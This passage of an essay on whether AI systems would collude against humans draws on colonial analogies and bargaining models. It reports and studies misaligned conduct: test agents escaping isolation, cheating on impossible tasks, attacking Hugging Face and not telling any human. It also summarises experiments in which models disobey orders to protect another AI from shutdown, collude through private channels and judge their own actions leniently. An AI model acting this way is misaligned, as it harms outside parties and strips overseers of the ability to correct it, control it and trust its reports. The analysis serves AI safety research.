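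Colonial history gives a reason to worry that rival AIs could respect each other's property while taking from humans. The rules agreed at the Berlin Conference protected European claims against other Europeans, and lawyers of the time mostly reserved full legal rights for states they called civilized. France could therefore take land from an African kingdom without making Britain fear for its own property.

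Dai objects to Hanson's hope for a different reason. If AIs can merge, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so there will be no shared law for humans to rely on. The form of settlement therefore matters to humans, because AIs that set up courts and contracts instead of merging might let humans use them too.

### Trade and specialized systems

Humans might also make themselves worth keeping as trading partners. One reader of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* expects AIs to compromise with people rather than attack them, because war is usually more wasteful than trade, whatever the two sides value. A and B divide the territory for the same reason. This reasoning supports peace between AIs at least as strongly as peace between AIs and humans, since two rival AIs could do each other more damage.

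It also requires humans to be strong enough to do serious damage in a war. Goldstein limits his model to AIs of roughly human-level power and says it does not apply to systems dramatically stronger than us. An AI that humans could barely harm would have little reason to bargain with them.

For AIs within that range, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in a 2024 paper that governments should let them own property, make contracts and sue people who break them. An AI without such rights might expect humans to switch it off or retrain it, and might attack first. If it could trade safely, a war would put its future profits at risk. Each side would then gain from the other's survival, the first of the five conditions in the colonial cases, even if they disagreed on values.

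Trade can continue even if AIs become better than people at everything, because an AI with limited time would still gain by leaving people the jobs where its advantage was smallest. But people might not be able to live on what it paid them. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a powerful AI acting alone would do better by stealing a person's property if the property was worth more, after subtracting the cost of taking it, than anything the person might produce with it. As AIs became more productive, they could make better use of the same land and power, so theft would become more attractive unless law or fear of the other AIs prevented it.

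Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, would try to avoid creating powerful rival AIs. In a 2019 report he proposed that developers build many specialized systems, each with a limited task, instead of general agents with long-term goals. People could ask several different systems to answer a question and others to criticize the answers. Each system would receive only the information it needed and keep no memory of earlier jobs. Such systems would have less reason to seek territory or make deals about it.

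This kind of diversity could help people stay in control, but it is less useful once they have lost control. An AI that only designs bridges, and forgets each one afterwards, could not protect anyone from an AI that ruled them. Drexler's limited tools would also do some jobs more slowly or less well than a general agent that remembers its work. Companies under pressure to compete might not accept that unless they were already worried about the danger.

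### When rivals cannot agree

Rivals do not always settle, even when a settlement would be better for both. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges considers a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems to be an existential risk in itself. He argues that giving each system the right goals would not be enough to deal with it.

The model shows how such a failure could happen. Suppose A and B are evenly matched this year, but A is growing faster and will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. A offers to split the territory 50–50 permanently. But next year A could demand new terms, because it would expect 90 − 20 = 70 from a war, while B would expect 10 − 20 = −10. If they shared the saving from peace equally, A would get 90 and B would get 10. B expects 30 from a war this year, so it attacks now unless something can hold A to its promise.

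Goldstein worries that AIs could make a deal with humans and later come back with new demands, because AIs may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. The same could happen between two AIs that were improving at different speeds. AIs that could merge would avoid this problem, since they would no longer be separate parties that could make new demands of each other. For AIs that could not merge, limiting how fast any of them improved would reduce the danger.

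In this situation B would actually use the inhabitants' help. With a 70 percent chance of winning this year's war, B would expect 50 instead of 30, so it could give them up to 20 without ending up worse off. The inhabitants would be more valuable as allies than in peacetime, but A and B would be fighting on their land. A war between AIs could kill a great many people, whichever side they had joined.

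The inhabitants would also have to make sure that B kept its promise to them. Once B had won, it would no longer need their help and could break its word, just as A could go back on a 50–50 division. Britain abandoned its Native allies in the peace treaty of 1783. The Guaraní did better because they already had their guns when they fought.

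## What AI agents have done when others like them misbehaved

The arguments about whether copies of an AI would stay united, and whether rival AIs would make deals, mostly concern systems that nobody has built. But companies already run thousands of AI agents at once, each a language model that carries out a task on a computer by itself. In July 2026, a large group of these agents took part in something that many of them recognized as wrong.

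OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent its own task and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for the analysis for free and could remove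 confidential information from their report.

### Who joined the attack

The agents were trying to pass their tests. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be done the way the instructions required, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them.

Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or the agents had agreed to divide it, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

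Many agents did more for the group than their tasks required. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing and would mainly benefit others. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds, and it seems to have gone ahead. A different agent, which had invented one kind of experiment, dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high.

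The agents' separate tasks therefore gave them conflicting interests, as critics of the idea of a united AI would expect. But the conflict was over which agent should take a risk for the group. The investigators did not notice any agents trying to use the others' work without contributing, and explicit trades of favours were rare.

### Refusals and reports

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. Very few changed what they did as a result. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

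Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided another agent was doing something malicious and refused to take any part in it. A second agent carried on with the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person outside the test, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. This is the clearest case in the report of one agent restraining another for an outsider's sake. But the agent that objected was not on Hugging Face's side, since its name on the board matches that of an agent that played a leading part in the attack.

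Other agents may have refused without the investigators noticing. If slightly more than 90 percent of the 533 agents joined, about 50 did not, but some of those may just have been busy with their own tasks.

The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about telling a human what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them told anyone. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report because no user was there, and they did not look for another way.

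Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One called for urgent containment there after finding a secret key. An agent that complained only on the board was appealing to the group whose behaviour was the problem. The friars on Hispaniola also began by preaching to the colonists they accused, but they could then take their case to the king.

### What the agents quarrelled about

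The agents did have disputes, mostly about how to run their joint projects. They had developed rules that let an agent claim a piece of work, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some agents ignored requests to hold off. One agent told everyone to wait, then found that somebody had changed its team's work anyway, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Another agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

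Impersonation was another problem, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another, with an unintended result. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers verify who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

These quarrels did not help Hugging Face. The agents agreed that somebody should do the job, but argued about who should do it and when. Their disputes may have wasted some time, but signed messages and clearer rules would have helped them work together better. The conquerors of Peru also fought bitterly among themselves, and the winners still took the Indians' labour.

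The attack lost most of its strength early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How much the lack of reports can tell us

Suppose 1,300 agents each had the same independent chance p of telling a human. The chance that none would is (1 − p)^1300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.23 percent. If no agent told a human, the 95 percent upper bound on p would therefore be roughly 0.2 percent. Even at that rate, at least one of the 500 independent officials imagined earlier would speak out about 63 percent of the time.

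But the agents in the attack were not independent. About 95 percent were instances of one model, a research system that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. They also read the same messages, and some treated the others' participation as a reason to join. If the 1,300 transcripts were only as informative as 50 independent decisions, the upper bound would be nearly 6 percent. If every agent was bound to make the same choice, they would count as a single observation, and we would learn very little about what a different model would do.

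The transcripts may also leave out some of the agents that behaved best. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so an agent that noticed the cheating and stayed off the board might not appear.

The circumstances also encouraged agents to join the attack. The impossible tasks pushed them towards cheating, and agents that could pass honestly might have been less interested in attacking. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have treated messages from other agents as instructions, but this question was outside the investigators' remit.

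Another difficulty is that AI did much of the analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand and did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

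The setting was also very different from AI custody. The agents were trying to score well on a test, OpenAI could still switch them off, and no human depended on them for food or safety. An agent that kept quiet about an attack on a company might speak out about a famine, though under AI custody other copies could delete it for doing so.

### Experiments on collusion and protection

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have also tested how models treat each other under more controlled conditions. In their experiment, first published in April 2026, following an order from a fictional company would have led to the shutdown of another AI (Toback 2026, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*). *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, at least sometimes disobeyed its instructions in order to protect the other AI.

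The highest rate at which the researchers found the models doing this was 99 percent, and most rates could be much lower. The models also protected some uncooperative peers, though less often than cooperative ones. This suggests that humans should not assume one AI will help them shut down another. But an AI facing shutdown may not have harmed anyone, and a model that would protect it might still act against one that was hurting people.

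Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to work as a team. They gave two members of each team a private channel but did not tell them to favour each other. With 11 of the 19 models, the pair did better relative to the rest of the team than it had without the channel. The pair's messages looked clearly more like collusion with only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, both counts rose to 15.

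The result without prompting is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Nakamura and colleagues counted any gain above zero. Even if the private channel made no difference, about half the models would probably have gained by chance. The 15 of 19 result is better evidence, but only that models will often collude when asked to.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied agents running on GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini after rewards had led them to collude. It reports that collusion can persist when the reward ends or when a new agent replaces one of the partners. The experiment used only pairs that had already colluded, so it does not show how often agents would start.

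An AI might also monitor its copies poorly even if it feels no loyalty to them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when they think it is their own. If an instance thinks of a copy's work as its own, it may excuse behaviour it would object to in a different AI.

These experiments measured whether models would collude with or protect each other, which is easier to test than whether one would report another to a human. Models sometimes report people. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model might contact journalists or the police about serious wrongdoing by its users if it had the means and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. This finding doesn't show whether it would have reported another AI.

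*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to break an organization's secrecy to protect the public, and that it may be right to require them to do so. It is a position paper rather than a study of how agents behave, but it addresses a problem some of the agents in July had when they considered telling a human and saw no easy way to do it. A developer could give every agent an address to write to, but this would help only while somebody outside the AI's control could act on the messages.

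### Whether a mixture of models behaves better

If copies tend to act alike, it might help to have different models work alongside each other, because one might refuse what the others accept. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered twelve models a secret alliance with another player in a game, and told them it would be unfair to the other players. The partners would get either a private message channel or secret advice on strategy. Ten models accepted at least 98 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer.

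An alliance needed both partners to agree, so a refusal could protect the other players. When offered secret advice, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time but nearly always chose Claude as their partner. Claude turned them down, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's proposed alliances and 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's went ahead. When offered the private channel, they chose Claude less often, and 30 and 23 percent of their proposed alliances went ahead, respectively.

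This protection depended on which partners the other models chose. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always invited GPT-4.1 to share the secret advice, and about 97 percent of its offers led to an alliance. Claude could refuse to join an alliance, but it could not stop two other willing models from forming one.

The refusals also depended on how the researchers worded the offer. When they described the same alliance neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice 49 percent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the advice 90 percent of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. An AI looking for partners would presumably not describe its plan to them as unfair.

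Claude also refused tools that all players could have used on equal terms, which Qwen always accepted. Claude's refusals may therefore have come more from a general reluctance to accept extra tools in a game than from concern for fairness.

Mixing different models sometimes makes hardly any difference. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Two copies of the same model settled on about $1.79, above the competitive price. When a smaller model replaced one copy, the larger model charged about $1.75 and the smaller one about $1.80, so customers gained almost nothing. But both models belonged to the same family, and models of different sizes may still have the same goals. *COLOSSEUM* also offers little evidence on mixed teams, since most of its teams ran on a single model.

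The July attack involved two OpenAI models, which may have differed in how readily they joined. OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents that used the board and found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol supplied about 5 percent of the 700 attackers, roughly 35 of its 122 agents joined, or 29 percent, compared with about 62 percent of the research model's agents.

These figures are rough, and Wijk and colleagues do not make the comparison. The Sol agents might have run at different times or had less time to join. Even if Sol was more reluctant, none of its agents told a human what was happening.
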